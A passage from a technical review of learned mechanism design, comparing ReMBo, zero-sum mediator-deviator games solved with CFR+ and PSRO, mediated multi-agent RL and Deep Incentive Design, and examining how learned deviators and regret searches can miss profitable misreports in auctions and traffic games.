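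| Repeated Stag Hunt | 2 | Prefers stag or prefers rabbit | Which animal to hunt |
| Lane changing | 15 or 30 | One of two destinations | A lane, at three points on the road |
| 3-destination congestion | 10 | One of three destinations | A route from a shared start |
| Intersection congestion | 10 | A start and a destination | A route |

In the lane-changing game, a third of the drivers enter at each of three steps. A driver earns 20 for reaching the right destination and loses

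$$\text{delay}=\frac{u+c}{k}\times m$$

at each step. Here $u$ is the number of drivers in the same stretch of lane or further ahead in it, $c$ is the number whose lane changes hold the driver up, and $k$ is the number who enter per step. The factor $m$ is 1 in lane 1 and 3 in lane 2. In the congestion games, a road costs each of its users either a fixed 1 or the fraction of all drivers who are on it.

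Three cooperative learners trained on every game twice, once to maximise welfare alone and once with the incentive losses added. MA-TD3 is the actor-critic learner, with refinements from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* by Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018). VDN, from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* by Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), splits the team's value among the agents. DQN-T learns from the total reward.

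Both penalty weights were 50 in the matrix games and in lane changing. In the congestion games they were 20 for MA-TD3 and 100 for the other two learners. Each combination of game and learner ran with five random seeds, and the plots show the median, with the lower and upper quartiles as error bars. With five runs, the quartiles are the second-lowest and second-highest results, so the error bars exclude the best and worst runs.

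### Measuring the gaps

For Chicken and Stag Hunt, brute-force search gives exact gaps, averaged over rounds. For the traffic games, the gaps are critics' estimates. Guresti and colleagues saved the mechanism's policies at intervals during training, then scored all of them with the critics from the end of training. Those critics were trained to predict play under the latest mechanism, so their estimates for the early ones may be inaccurate. The end of each curve is therefore better evidence than how fast it falls.

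Each system's gap also comes from its own critics' estimates. ReMBo trains its mechanism to lower the gain from deviating that its critics estimate, so it can benefit from their errors in a way the plain learners cannot.

The critics' estimates can be checked against the exact gaps in the two matrix games, because the appendix plots the estimates for both. Guresti and colleagues do not discuss this comparison or quantify the error. The two sets of curves may also use different units. A deviation that gains 1 in every round has an exact gap of 1, but a critic that predicts discounted totals would value it at about 100. It is therefore safer to compare how the curves rank the six systems than to compare their heights. Even close agreement would be weak evidence that the critics are accurate in the traffic games, because Chicken has no changing state and only 16 combinations of types and actions,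 a tiny fraction of what the critics must cover with 30 drivers.

Simulating the deviations would be a more informative check. When Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3, they compared their critics' estimates with the average return over 1,000 simulated episodes. For ReMBo, one simulated driver could take the actions that the deviation critic rates highest while the others follow the mechanism. That driver's average return would measure the payoff from deviating instead of predicting it.

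### Chicken and Stag Hunt: a price for better incentives

In both matrix games, the plain learners achieved the highest welfare, and MA-TD3 generally did best. ReMBo's welfare was usually fairly close, and its IC and IR gaps were smaller than those of the learner it was built on. The difference was largest for the IC gap in Chicken, where the plain learners' gaps were several times ReMBo's.

Some loss of welfare was to be expected, given the payoffs. In Stag Hunt, catching a stag takes both players. A player who prefers stag earns 3 from a joint stag hunt and 1 from hunting rabbit. A player who prefers rabbit earns 2 from a joint stag hunt and 3 from hunting rabbit. Hunting stag alone earns nothing. When players with different preferences meet, their total welfare is highest if they hunt stag together, at 5 compared with 4 if both hunt rabbit. But the player who prefers rabbit can earn 3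 instead of 2 by ignoring the advice or staying out, and no punishment can prevent this, because hunting rabbit earns that player 3 whatever the other does.

The table compares some deterministic rules for the two games. The per-round figures follow from the published payoffs, assuming equally likely types, and are not experimental results.

| Rule | Welfare | Player 1's IC gap | Player 2's IC gap |
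|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: highest welfare | 5.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stag Hunt: stag only if both prefer it | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken: highest welfare | 3.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Chicken: risk-averse players swerve, risk-taking players dare | 3.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chicken: as above, but player 2 always dares | 2.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

A perfectly trained ReMBo would therefore earn less than a perfectly trained cooperative learner in both games. It could remove the gap completely in Stag Hunt but not in Chicken.

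The last row shows why the penalty weight matters. Making player 2 always dare halves the total IC gap but lowers welfare by 0.75. If only welfare and the total IC gap counted, this rule would score higher at any penalty weight above 3, and the experiments used 50. Guresti and colleagues report one pair of weights for each learner and game, so their results do not show how much welfare falls with each reduction in the gap.

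### Lane changing and congestion: higher welfare as well

In the lane-changing game, ReMBo typically learned faster and finished with higher welfare than the plain learners, with VDN the only exception. ReMBo also had smaller IC and IR gaps, although plain VDN slowly became competitive on both.

VDN received no penalty for bad incentives, so its progress suggests that good advice in this game is already close to what drivers want to do. The first five drivers to enter illustrate this, if one ignores destinations and lane changes. With four drivers in lane 1 and one in lane 2, the delay is 0.8 for each driver in lane 1 and 0.6 for the driver in lane 2. Switching would raise a lane 1 driver's delay to 1.2 and the lane 2 driver's to 1.0, so no driver wants to switch. This split also has the lowest total delay, 3.8, so a learner that finds the best routing here also gives advice that drivers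 want to follow.

Welfare results in the congestion games were more mixed, with ReMBo ahead in several cases. But every version of ReMBo had considerably smaller IC and IR gaps than the plain learner it was built on.

With congestion costs of this kind, the advice that is best for the group can differ from what each driver wants to do. In a simpler network than either in the paper, suppose ten drivers choose between a road that always costs 1 and a road that costs the fraction of drivers on it. Total cost is lowest, at 7.5, with five drivers on each road, but a driver on the fixed-cost road could then cut their cost from 1 to 0.6 by switching. Nobody gains by switching only when at least nine drivers use the variable-cost road, and the total is then at least 9.1. A cooperative learner that minimizes total cost will therefore give advice that some drivers want to ignore, and a penalty can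 make a difference.

ReMBo's smaller IR gap could come from a better deal for participants or from harsher treatment of agents who leave. Guresti and colleagues train a policy for the agents who remain when one leaves. With the plain learners, this policy is trained only to benefit the remaining agents, but ReMBo also trains it to deter leaving. Plotting the value of participating and the value of leaving separately would show which explanation is right.

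### Why a penalty might raise welfare

A penalty cannot raise the highest achievable welfare, because a plain learner could in principle find any mechanism that ReMBo finds. Where ReMBo achieved higher welfare, the plain learner must not have reached its optimum. This also affects the comparison of incentives, because drivers gain more from ignoring poor advice. Some of ReMBo's advantage on the IC gap may therefore come from better routing.

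Guresti and colleagues attribute the higher welfare to better exploration, which they think comes from deviation data in the shared replay buffer. The effect appeared in both kinds of traffic game, so they doubt that poorly chosen training settings fully explain it, but they say it needs further investigation.

Two details of the method count against the conjecture. First, in the published pseudocode, no deviator's games enter the buffer. Second, the plain learners also train an opt-out deviator, which Guresti and colleagues need to measure the IR gap, so if training that deviator added useful trajectories, the plain learners should have benefited too.

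Research on shared buffers only partly supports the idea. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019) reports that agents learning in parallel can benefit from each other's exploration on Atari games. However, sharing worked poorly without a trust region, which limits learning from data too far from the current policy. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023) let agents share transitions. Agents learned faster when they shared only the small fraction with the largest prediction errors, but indiscriminate sharing did not bring the same benefit. ReMBo draws from its buffer at random, without such a filter.

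Another possible explanation is credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's actions produced a shared reward. Sunehag and colleagues describe a football team that learns only from its total goals. The team tends to score less when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting. They note that such problems grow with the number of agents, because most of the team's reward then doesn't depend on any one agent. With 30 drivers, the total reward is a very noisy measure of whether one driver chose the right lane.

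ReMBo's incentive losses add a separate signal for each driver. They shrink when $V_i$, the value of being honest and obedient, rises, and the sum of these values is social welfare. The losses therefore also push welfare up, one driver at a time, and most strongly early in training, when the advice is poor and drivers can gain from many deviations. VDN already divides the team's value among the agents, so it should gain least from this signal, and it was the only learner that ReMBo did not improve in lane changing. If the gains came from better exploration instead, it is not obvious why VDN would not improve too, since all three versions of ReMBo use a shared buffer. This is only indirect evidence that the separate signals explain the gains.

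An ablation could separate the two explanations by varying the data and the losses independently:

| | No incentive losses | Incentive losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Buffer without deviators' games** | Plain learner | ReMBo as published in the pseudocode |
| **Buffer with deviators' games** | Tests the effect of the data alone | Tests both together |

All four versions would need the same number of simulated steps. If the conjecture is right, adding deviators' games should raise the plain learner's welfare even without a penalty. If credit assignment is the cause, those games should have little effect, and the plain learner should improve once it has a separate critic for each agent's own reward. Lowe and colleagues built MADDPG with such critics, whereas the welfare critic in MA-TD3 predicts only the agents' total reward.

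A further test would train a plain learner entirely on the buffer that ReMBo fills. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this design to separate the effect of data from the effect of learning. One agent played Atari games while an identical agent with different starting weights trained on the same batches. The passive agent usually did much worse. Replacing 10–20% of its data with its own play reduced the gap substantially, and replacing half removed it. The test should therefore compare a passive learner trained on ReMBo's data with a passive learner trained on data from another plain run, because a passive learner could do worse than an ordinary plain learner even if ReMBo's data were better.

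### How much the comparison with cooperative learners proves

The plain learners maximise total reward, with no penalty when an agent could gain by deviating. A smaller incentive gap than theirs shows that the penalty works, but the remaining gap could still be large. In Chicken, a gap several times smaller than the plain learner's could still be well above 0.25 per player. In the lane-changing game, a gap of 1 would be only 5% of the reward for arriving, but it would equal the whole delay a driver faces when the first five all choose lane 1. Whether a driver would disobey for that much depends on how hard it is to work out a better route.

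The welfare comparison also depends on how strong the plain learners are. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes MADDPG, the basis of MA-TD3, as no longer widely used because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better. ReMBo's lead in lane changing might shrink against a stronger learner, especially since plain VDN already matched it.

Selfish learners would be a useful additional baseline. Each would know its own type and train only on its own reward, without advice from a mechanism. If they reached an equilibrium, none could gain by changing its behaviour, so comparing them with a mechanism that has similar incentives would show how much welfare the mechanism adds. In the two-road example, the total cost would be between 9.1 and 10 with selfish drivers, against 7.5 with the best routing. A mechanism with a total cost near 9 would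 be hardly better than no mechanism, even if its gap were small and far below a cooperative learner's.

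## Designer against deviator as a zero-sum game

ReMBo's training does not guarantee a small incentive gap. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) obtains a guarantee by rewriting the design problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. One player, the mediator, chooses the mechanism, and the other, the deviator, looks for a profitable departure from honesty and obedience. The designer can then use the powerful algorithms that exist for two-player zero-sum games, including those behind superhuman poker programs.

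### A single deviator for all agents

The original game has $n$ agents and a mediator, who can receive reports and give advice at many points during play. Let $\mu$ be the mediator's strategy and $u_0(\mu)$ the designer's payoff, such as revenue or welfare, when everyone is honest and obedient. Let $g_i(\mu,x_i)$ be agent $i$'s average gain from switching to another strategy $x_i$. The designer wants to solve

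$$\max_\mu\ u_0(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{x_i} g_i(\mu,x_i)\le 0\ \text{ for every agent } i .$$

The strategy $x_i$ can depend only on what agent $i$ would know at each point, so this is the standard definition of incentive compatibility and not the stricter Definition 2, where the deviator knows everyone's type.

The mediator may also randomise. A fifty-fifty lottery between two mechanisms has exactly the average of their revenues, and any given deviation gains the average of its gains under each. Payoffs are therefore linear in the mediator's strategy, as the standard theory of zero-sum games requires. ReMBo's deterministic policies do not have this property.

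As in ReMBo, the first step is to replace the constraints with a penalty:

$$\max_\mu\min_{x}\ u_0(\mu)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n g_i(\mu,x_i).$$

Zhang and colleagues turn this formula into a game with the following rules:

1. Chance decides, with probability one half, whether anyone deviates. If so, it picks one of the $n$ agents, each with equal probability. The deviator learns the result, but the mediator does not.
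2. The original game takes place. The deviator plays for the chosen agent, and all other agents are honest and obedient.
3. If the deviator played for agent $i$, the mediator receives $-2\lambda n u_i$, where $u_i$ is what agent $i$ earned. If nobody deviated, the mediator receives $2u_0+2\lambda\sum_i u_i$. The deviator receives the negative of the mediator's payoff.

To check that this matches the formula, write $u_i^{h}$ for what agent $i$ earns by honesty and $u_i^{d}$ for what it earns when the deviator plays for it. The mediator's expected payoff is

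$$\tfrac12\Big(2u_0+2\lambda\sum_i u_i^{h}\Big)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1n\sum_i\big(-2\lambda n\,u_i^{d}\big)=u_0-\lambda\sum_i\big(u_i^{d}-u_i^{h}\big).$$

The factors of 2 and $n$ cancel the probabilities. The mediator must not know whether anyone is deviating. If it did, it could treat honest agents well and deviators badly, which no real mechanism could do.

In a small example that is not from the paper, one bidder values an item at 0.5 or 1, with equal probability, and always receives it. The bidder pays 0.5 after reporting the low value and $p$ after reporting the high one, where $p$ is between 0.5 and 1. Average revenue from honest reports is $(0.5+p)/2$. A high-value bidder saves $p-0.5$ by reporting the low value, so the average gain from lying is $(p-0.5)/2$.

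When $p=0.7$ and $\lambda=2$, revenue averages 0.6, and an honest bidder earns 0.3 half the time, or 0.15 on average. If nobody deviates, the mediator receives $2(0.6)+4(0.15)=1.8$. A deviator always reports the low value and earns 0.25 on average, so the mediator receives $-4(0.25)=-1$. The two cases average to $(1.8-1)/2=0.4$, which equals revenue of 0.6 minus twice the average gain from deviating, 0.1.

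Subtracting the designer's revenue from the deviator's payoff makes the game zero-sum, as it would in ALGnet's auction game. Rewriting the game this way also works because the designer knows in advance that the agents should be honest and obey in equilibrium. In a general leader-follower game, the leader has to work out how the followers will respond, which Zhang and colleagues note is usually much harder.

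### Why the multiplier causes trouble

Zhang and colleagues prove that above some critical multiplier $\lambda^*$, the penalised game has exactly the same solutions as the original problem. In the example, $\lambda^*=1$ because raising $p$ by 0.1 adds 0.05 to both revenue and the average gain from lying. With any larger multiplier, the penalty grows faster than revenue, so the mediator sets $p=0.5$.

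The earlier first-price example had no critical multiplier because bids could be any number, so a small overcharge raised regret only in proportion to its square. The theorem covers games with finitely many types and actions, where regret grows in proportion to the overcharge itself.

The designer usually doesn't know $\lambda^*$, and it can be very large. It also depends on the units, since halving the agents' utilities while leaving the designer's payoff unchanged doubles it. For an arbitrary multiplier, the paper bounds each agent's incentive gap by

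$$\frac{R+\delta}{\lambda},$$

where $R$ is the difference between the designer's highest and lowest possible payoffs. The duality gap $\delta$ measures how far the two players are from equilibrium. It is the total that they could still gain if each switched to a best response against the other's current strategy.

The first part of this bound holds without a zero-sum game. If a mechanism with no gap exists, any global optimum of a penalised objective must do at least as well as that mechanism, so the optimum's total gap is at most $R/\lambda$. But in Chicken, no deterministic mechanism has a zero gap under Definition 2. For the bound to apply to ReMBo, training would also have to find the global optimum.

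A large multiplier shrinks the gap but also widens the range of rewards. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, a game with two agents and $\lambda=25$ has payoffs from $-100$ to $102$. A revenue improvement of 0.01 changes the mediator's payoff by only 0.02, and only in games where nobody deviates. Reinforcement learning has to detect such differences from sampled games, and the number of samples needed grows with the square of the noise. Zhang and colleagues tried a deep reinforcement learning method on this game and found the two incompatible because of the large reward range. In ReMBo, the critics learn the agents' own rewards, which don't have this wide range, but the penalty weight of 50 multiplies any error in the gains they estimate.

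Tabular methods, which store a separate number for every decision point, reach high precision and don't have this problem. On 23 benchmark games, Zhang and colleagues compared learning in the penalised game with linear programming, the previous approach. Learning was usually faster, often by more than a factor of ten. In a three-player version of Leduc poker with 1.3 million nodes, learning found a near-optimal equilibrium of one type in 67 seconds, while the linear program was still running after an hour.

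### A revenue target instead of a multiplier

For deep reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues use a second game that asks only whether some incentive-compatible mechanism can reach a target $\tau$ for revenue or welfare. All rewards in the original game lie between 0 and 1. The rules are:

1. The deviator chooses either to check the target or to play for a particular agent $i$.
2. If the deviator checks the target, everyone is honest and obedient, and the mediator receives $u_0-\tau$.
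3. If the deviator picks agent $i$, a coin toss decides whether it may actually deviate. The mediator receives $-2u_i$ if it may and $2u_i$ if it may not.

The coin toss again makes the expected payoff equal to minus the gain from deviating. Every payoff lies between $-2$ and 2, however hard the incentive problem is, because the deviator's choice of what to attack has replaced the multiplier. In the first game with $\lambda=25$, the range of payoffs was about 50 times as wide.

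Against a fixed mechanism $\mu$, the deviator attacks the weakest point, so the mediator gets

$$\min\Big\{u_0(\mu)-\tau,\ -\max_{i,\,x_i} g_i(\mu,x_i)\Big\}.$$

If an incentive-compatible mechanism can reach the target, the value of the game is zero, because the deviator can always pick an agent and play honestly. If none can, the value is negative. If a mechanism guarantees the designer at least $-\epsilon$, it misses the target by at most $\epsilon$, and no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ on average by deviating.

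The designer finds the highest achievable target by binary search, starting with the interval from 0 to 1. Each round tests the midpoint and keeps the upper half if the mediator can achieve at least $-\epsilon$, or the lower half if the value is provably negative. Seven rounds narrow the interval to less than 0.01. If each game is solved to precision $\epsilon$, the final mechanism is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, and its payoff to the designer is at least the true optimum minus $2\epsilon$.

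The search can also return a revenue above the true optimum. In the one-bidder example, the best truthful revenue is 0.5. Suppose the target is 0.6. The mediator does best with $p=0.6$, which earns 0.55 from honest bidders, 0.05 short of the target, and leaves an average gain from lying of 0.05. With a precision of 0.05, the search accepts this mechanism. Its revenue exceeds 0.5 only because bidders are assumed not to exploit the incentive gap. Zhang and colleagues warn that in general, the payoff of an approximate equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from that of an exact one, so a revenue figure means little without the incentive gap.

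The binary search solves several games instead of one, but each only has to be solved to a precision of about $\epsilon$, whereas the first game must be solved to about $\epsilon/\lambda^*$ to guarantee the same payoff. With tabular methods, the first game is often the better choice, and it was typically two to four times faster on the larger three-player benchmarks.

### Solving the game with PSRO

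The solver for the large auctions is PSRO, short for policy-space response oracles. It is a deep learning version of the double oracle algorithm, which keeps a growing list of strategies for each player and repeats two steps:

1. Work out the payoffs when each strategy on one list plays each strategy on the other, and find the equilibrium of this smaller game. It is usually a lottery over the strategies on each list.
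2. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's lottery, and add it to that player's list.

In the one-bidder example with a target of 0.5, suppose the mediator's list contains only $p=1$ and the deviator's list contains only the revenue check. The mediator beats the target by 0.25. The deviator's best response is to play for the bidder and always report the low value, and the mediator then loses 0.25 on average. The mediator's best response is then $p=0.5$. Neither player can improve further, and the algorithm has found the best truthful price.

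Keeping old strategies matters because simple alternation can cycle. A mechanism trained only against the latest lie may become vulnerable again to an earlier one. The lottery in step 1 includes earlier lies whenever they are still useful to the deviator.

In a large game, nobody can compute the best responses in step 2 exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore train them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes successful actions more likely while limiting how much the policy changes at each update. If training misses a profitable lie, the search may accept a target that no truthful mechanism can reach. The search may also reject an achievable target because training missed a good mechanism, and the designer then loses revenue.

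PSRO's final mechanism is also a lottery, which selects one of the trained networks at the start of each game. The lottery can be incentive compatible even if some of its networks are not, because a lie that benefits an agent under one network may hurt that agent under another. An agent who found out which network was in use could still exploit it, a problem that ReMBo's public advice avoids.

PSRO's accuracy in large games is uncertain. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared solvers on five games with millions of decision points, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see all of their opponent's moves. These games are still small enough to compute exactly how much a worst-case opponent could win, which is called exploitability. Across more than 7,000 training runs, PSRO and other specialised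 methods did not outperform PPO and similar algorithms that played against themselves.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports a PSRO variant that was less exploitable than the methods it was compared with in card and dice games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues caution that results in small games like Leduc are weak evidence about large ones, because success in small games depends on playing a handful of familiar situations very precisely.

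The binary search's guarantee holds for any solver that reaches the required precision, so a designer can replace PSRO with a better solver without changing the games. The results above suggest trying PPO in self-play, which is much simpler to run. However, the search needs proof that the value is negative before it rejects a target, and self-play does not provide it.

### Two sequential auctions

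Zhang and colleagues first designed an auction small enough for tabular methods. Two bidders, each with a budget of 1, compete for one item in each of two rounds. Their values for each item are drawn at random from 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. A second-price auction is strategyproof for a single item but not here, because spending in the first round limits what a bidder can spend in the second. For example, a bidder who wins an item worth ¾ for ¾ gains nothing and has only ¼ left for the second round.

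They solved the first game with $\lambda=25$, using CFR+, an algorithm developed for poker that adjusts the strategy separately at each decision point. After 10,000 iterations, the duality gap was about $4.2\times10^{-4}$. The resulting auction earned more than every second-price auction they tested, with or without a minimum price. It earned less than a first-price auction would if bidders bid their true values, but real bidders would bid less.

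The paper describes the learned auction as provably incentive compatible. The general bound above is too weak to show this, because the two budgets allow revenue of up to 2, so the bound is about $2/25=0.08$. If 25 is above the critical multiplier $\lambda^*$, a stronger bound limits the total gap to at most $\delta/(\lambda-\lambda^*)$, or about 0.00002 if $\lambda^*$ is 5. One can also compute each bidder's best response exactly in a game this small, so the evidence does not depend on a learned deviator.

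The auction gives an item away for free 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that this need not waste revenue, because it can encourage bidders to spend their budgets earlier, which makes bidding more competitive. Economists designing auctions by hand had recently found the same technique.

Applying PSRO with PPO to the second game reproduced the results of this auction with a small error. Zhang and colleagues then used it on an auction too large for tabular methods, with four rounds, values drawn from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and again a budget of 1 for each bidder. The learned auction earned about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1.

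With the published values, running Myerson's optimal single-item auction separately in each round would earn about 0.99, even without budget limits. The highest values in the four rounds sum to 1.39 on average, which is the most that bidders would be willing to pay in total. Revenue of 1.1 is therefore possible, but a truthful auction can earn that much only by linking the rounds, for example by making later prices depend on earlier bids. Alternatively, some of the revenue may come from profitable lies that the deviator failed to find.

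Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that best responses learned by deep reinforcement learning are inexact, so their figures may also be inexact. They expect the figures to be reasonably accurate because the method reproduced the tabular results on a smaller auction. That is encouraging, but the smaller auction has half as many rounds and fewer possible values, so a deviator has far fewer strategies to search. The guarantee requires a known precision $\epsilon$, which nobody has established for the four-round auction.

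### Mediators with learned multipliers

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the agents act as the deviator. Ivanov and colleagues train ordinary selfish learners, and those that let the mediator act for them form a coalition. A mediator trained only to maximise the coalition's welfare can fail because some agents prefer to stay out.

A public good game with three agents shows the problem. Each agent either keeps one unit or contributes it, and every contributed unit returns ⅔ to each agent. If two agents join and the mediator contributes for both, they each gain ⅓, while the outsider gains 4/3 without contributing. The outsider would gain only 1 by joining, so it stays out.

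Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints, both of which require joining to be worth at least as much as staying out. The incentive-compatibility constraint applies to agents in the coalition and resembles what earlier sections called individual rationality. The encouragement constraint applies to agents outside it and is meant to prevent free-riding. Each constraint has its own multiplier, which training adjusts by

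$$\log\lambda_i\leftarrow\log\lambda_i-\alpha\big(V_i^{\text{in}}-V_i^{\text{out}}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and a critic estimates both values. The multiplier grows while staying out pays better and shrinks once joining does. A designer therefore doesn't have to guess a penalty weight, as in ReMBo.

Raising the incentive-compatibility multiplier makes the mediator put more weight on an agent's own reward when acting for that agent, while raising the encouragement multiplier makes it put negative weight on outsiders' rewards. In the public good game, the best solution is for a coalition of two to contribute only 75% of the time, which lowers the outsider's reward to exactly 1 and removes the advantage of staying out. The trained mediator learned a probability of 77.4%. By calculation, this leaves the third agent a gain of about 0.04 from staying out, so the result is close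 to an equilibrium but not exactly one.

The constraints mattered more in larger groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reward in the one-step game with 25 agents was 0.82 with the constraints and 0.01 without them. In a version with ten agents and ten turns, it was 0.73 with them and 0 without.

Agents can also commit for several steps at a time, which relaxes the constraints because joining only has to benefit them over the whole period. In one two-step game, the first agent loses 1 from cooperation in the first step and gains 2 in the second. It joined 99% of the time when agents had to commit for both steps, but only 1% of the time at the start when they could decide at every step. ReMBo cannot use this approach, because an agent who follows its advice in one step is free to disobey in the next.

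Zhang and colleagues point out that this work offers no theoretical guarantees. The agents also have no types to misreport, and those who join cannot disobey, so an agent can deviate only by refusing to join.

### Predicting the equilibrium instead of training a deviator

Deep Incentive Design, by Thoma and colleagues, predicts how agents will behave under the chosen incentives and adjusts those incentives to improve the outcome. It doesn't require agents to be honest or obedient. In one of its tasks, an employer cannot see how hard each worker tried, so it promises payments that depend on the project's result.

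The mechanism generator is a network that maps a description of the problem to payments. It learns from gradients that pass through a frozen equilibrium predictor. Since one game can have many equilibria, the method always uses the one with maximum entropy, whose probabilities are spread most evenly. Small changes in payments then usually cause small changes in the predicted behaviour, which makes the gradients useful.

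The method works with two kinds of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by choosing another action after seeing its recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker because it rules out only deviations chosen before the agent sees its recommendation. Both allow a tolerance of 0.01.

Thoma and colleagues recalculated the equilibria with an exact solver to measure how much the results depended on the predictor. The table shows the average improvement in the employer's payoff over offering no payments.

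| Type of equilibrium | According to the predictor | According to the exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |

With correlated equilibria, four-fifths of the improvement disappeared. The share of cases in which the payments did no harm also fell, from 79% to 52%. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator may be exploiting the predictor's errors, and propose continuing to train the predictor on the games the generator produces. Errors in ReMBo's critics could be exploited in the same way, but here an exact solver shows how large the effect can be.

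### Guarantees, scale and deviations

The approaches differ in what they guarantee, the size of the problems they have handled and the deviations they consider.

| Work | How it finds gains from deviating | Guarantee | Largest tests | Deviations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guresti and colleagues | Critics inside a penalty-based joint loss | None for the trained mechanism | 30 drivers | Lying and disobeying together; staying out |
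| Zhang and colleagues | A deviator in a zero-sum game | Near-optimal $\epsilon$-equilibrium if every game is solved to precision $\epsilon$ | 1.4 million nodes with tabular methods; two bidders and four rounds with deep learning | Any strategy open to one agent in the game |
| Ivanov and colleagues | Selfish learners and the mediator's critic | None | 25 agents for one step; 10 agents for ten turns | Refusing to join |
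| Thoma and colleagues | A network that predicts equilibria | None for the learned predictor | Two players with 16 actions each | Choosing another action; there are no private types |

The zero-sum approach has the strongest theory and covers the most deviations. Agents can lie and disobey at every step based on what they have learned so far, and the designer can include staying out as an action. But the guarantee is firmly established only where the solver's precision is known, which in these experiments is the tabular games. In the four-round auction, the evidence for incentive compatibility depends on a learned best response, much as ReMBo's depends on learned critics.

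ReMBo handles far more agents, partly because it never trains a full best response. Deep Incentive Design is hard to scale to many agents because its computation grows with the number of joint actions. Two agents with 16 actions each have 256 joint actions, and ten would have about a trillion.

The target game could in principle be applied to ReMBo's traffic problems. One deviator network could play for any of the 30 drivers, with the driver's number and type as inputs. Rewards would stay between $-2$ and 2 after rescaling, whereas the largest payoffs in the first game grow with the number of agents. The designer could keep the advice public by showing all of it to the deviator. Requiring deterministic advice would be a bigger change, because payoffs would no longer be linear in the mediator's choices and the guarantee would no longer apply.

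None of these methods tests whether several agents could gain by deviating together. Ivanov and colleagues leave this to future work because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents, and 25 agents can form more than 33 million. Drivers who share an app or bidders who know each other could coordinate a lie that none of them would find profitable alone.

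## How a test with a learned deviator can fail, and how to strengthen it

In the four-round auction and in ReMBo's traffic games, the evidence for incentive compatibility is that a learned deviator gained little by deviating. This kind of test gives much stronger evidence when the deviator succeeds than when it fails. If the deviator earns 0.3 more than an honest agent, the incentive gap is at least 0.3, whatever method produced the deviator. If it earns no more, either the gap is zero or the search missed a profitable deviation.

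A learned deviator can easily miss a profitable deviation. Suppose a driver gains only by making one particular sequence of 20 choices between two lanes, and every other sequence earns the same as obedience. A learner that explores at random tries the right sequence about once in a million games, and the rewards from the other games don't help it choose what to try next.

### Four auction networks, tested again

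The clearest evidence of how much a search can miss comes from one-shot auctions. You et al. re-tested RegretNet, ALGnet and two later networks, RegretFormer and CITransNet. RegretFormer is the attention-based network that Ivanov et al. introduced with their regret budget. CITransNet also takes descriptions of the bidders and items as input.

The published tests of all four networks use gradient ascent to look for profitable misreports, but their settings differ widely. RegretNet's test uses 1,000 random starting bids and takes 2,000 steps from each. ALGnet's uses 300 starts and 300 steps, CITransNet's 100 starts and 200 steps, and RegretFormer's a single start and 1,000 steps. The step size is 0.1 for RegretNet and RegretFormer and 0.001 for the other two. You et al. swapped these settings among three of the networks, in auctions with three bidders and ten items. The table gives the regret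 each search found, in thousandths.

| Search used | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

No search was best for every network. ALGnet's search found the least regret in RegretNet and by far the most in RegretFormer. You and colleagues attribute the RegretFormer result to the search's smaller steps. A large step can jump over a narrow peak in the bidder's utility.

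Small steps have the opposite weakness, because the search may stop before it reaches the peak. In the earlier first-price example, a bidder with a value of 0.8 does best by bidding 0.4. From any starting bid, 300 steps with a step size of 0.001 cover only 45% of the distance to 0.4. This hardly matters with one item, because one of 300 random starts will probably land near 0.4. With ten items, the chance that a random start lies within 0.1 of the best bid on every item is about one in ten million. The results fit this explanation. With two items, ALGnet's own search found at least 96% of the regret that an exhaustive search found, but with three bidders and ten items, it found only about a third of the best estimate of regret.

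A longer search can find more regret, but it takes much more time. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, a search with 300 starts and 100 steps took 3 hours and found a regret of 0.00015. With 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps, the search took 217 hours and found 0.00524, which is 35 times as much. The estimate had levelled off by then, but it could still be too low. For RegretFormer, a search with the same number of starts and steps found a regret of 0.011, and a better search later found 0.366.

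### One-item lies as a check and a starting point

You and colleagues also derived a lower bound on regret that needs no gradient search. Let $\mathrm{rgt}_{i,j}$ be the most that bidder $i$ can gain by lying about item $j$ alone. Then

$$\mathrm{rgt}_i\;\ge\;\max_j\,\mathrm{rgt}_{i,j},$$

because a lie about one item is among the lies the bidder could tell. They compute each $\mathrm{rgt}_{i,j}$ by trying 1,000 evenly spaced bids. With ten items, this takes 10,000 evaluations per bidder, while trying every combination of bids would take $10^{30}$.

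For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the bound is 0.00217. ALGnet's own search found only 0.00156, so it missed even some lies that change a single bid.

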